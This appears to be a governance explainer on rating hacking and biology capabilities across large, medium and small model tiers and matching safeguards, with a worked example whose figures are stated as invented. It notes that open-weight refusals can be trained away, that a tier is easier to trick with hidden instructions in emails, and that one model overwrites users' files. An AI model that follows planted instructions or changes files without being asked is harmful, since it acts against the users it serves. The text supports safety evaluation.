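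Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists strict conditions for access: background checks on organisations, separate logins for each user and a ban on sharing or reselling access. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use it. More than 650 organisations take part, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. With that many participants, a stolen login or a dishonest employee is a realistic risk, so Google should keep monitoring approved users too.

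### Small open-weight models

None of these designs works for a model whose weights are public. Anyone can run it without filters or account monitoring, at any reasoning-effort setting and for as long as they like. They can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't take back downloaded copies if it later discovers that the model is dangerous.

Running a small model on one's own hardware can also be very cheap. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $10 on average, less than with either model in the earlier example. The attacker also has no account that can be banned. Before releasing the weights, the developer should test the model with its refusals trained away and with a much larger budget than it would use for a hosted model of the same size, and should leave a wide margin for better tools and cheaper computing. Protection has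 to come from what the model doesn't know or can't do, so filtering dangerous material out of the training data matters more here than training the model to refuse.

Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task as Luna, a filter on Luna no longer keeps that ability from a competent attacker. The filter can still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run their own model, and it records attempts. The developer should weigh these smaller benefits against the false alarms, and may reasonably loosen the filter for that task.

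### A procedure for rating and safeguarding a family

Suppose a developer is about to release three models, Large, Medium and Small. Its framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the lower one if it can write working exploits for 40% of a set of known flaws, and the upper one if it can break into widely used, hardened software by itself. In biology, the threshold is 60% on a test of designing new threats. All the numbers below are invented.

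The first step is to list what users can put together, including the highest effort setting, parallel modes, repeated calls and agents that customers build themselves. The developer plans to sell Small only at low effort, but it tests Small at high effort too, because it may want to change the setting later.

**2. Run quick tests on every tier.** The developer tries several effort settings and keeps each tier's best score.

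| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one long attempt | $10 | $4 | $1 |
| Quick hacking test | 71% | 52% | 33% |
| Quick biology test | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The order is clear in hacking. In biology, Medium is 2 points ahead of Large, which could be chance.

**3. The developer tries to clear the whole family where the top tier looks weak.** It tests Large thoroughly in biology, with refusals turned off, and Large scores 41%. A tier that beat Large by 10 points, five times the gap on the quick test, would still score only 51%, so all three tiers are below the threshold.

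**4. For the other thresholds, the developer starts with the middle tier.** Medium writes exploits for 46% of the known flaws, so it reaches the lower hacking threshold, and Large must reach it too. Small needs its own test. It succeeds on 22% of the flaws with one attempt each, and at least once on 43% with ten attempts each. Ten attempts cost only $10, and an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so the developer rates Small as reaching the threshold.

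In the test for the upper threshold, Medium fails all 600 attempts to break into hardened software, so its success rate is unlikely to be above 0.5%. The attempts cost $2,400. Small is weaker at hacking, so it is below the threshold too. Large breaks into two of the twelve programs, so it reaches the threshold. The developer has now rated three tiers against three thresholds with five thorough tests instead of nine.

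On the known flaws, each successful exploit costs an average of $4 ÷ 0.46 = $8.70 with Medium and $1 ÷ 0.22 = $4.55 with Small. Small is the cheapest source of ordinary exploits, at least for the easier flaws. If the developer protected only Large, attackers could still use Small to get them at that price.

Safeguards should match the harm. All three tiers get monitoring and account bans aimed at ordinary exploit writing. The Large tier also gets stricter classifiers for attacks on hardened software, and only vetted security teams can use it for that work. In biology, all three tiers keep the developer's usual refusals.

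**7. What happens to blocked requests.** If Large's stricter classifiers block a request, Medium can answer it, because Medium is below the upper threshold and has its own monitoring. The developer has agents that read strangers' emails or web pages stop and ask the user what to do instead, because Medium is easier to trick with hidden instructions.

The developer should test behavior and safeguards on every tier as sold. The monitors catch 94% of attacks on Large, 93% on Medium and 78% on Small, so the developer retrains Small's classifiers before release. Small also overwrites users' files twice as often as Large, so the developer requires user confirmation before Small changes anything it did not create.

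The record includes the date, tools, token budgets and number of attempts, as well as what would reopen the ratings. The developer will test again if it updates a tier, adds a mode that uses more compute than the tests did, or trains a tier further in one domain. A large price cut should also prompt a review, because at half the price, $10 would buy 20 attempts with Small instead of ten.

If the developer later wants to publish Small's weights, it has to go back to the first step, because its monitoring and account bans would no longer protect anyone. Small already reaches the lower hacking threshold, so the developer would need to show that releasing the weights would add little to what attackers can already do with other public models.
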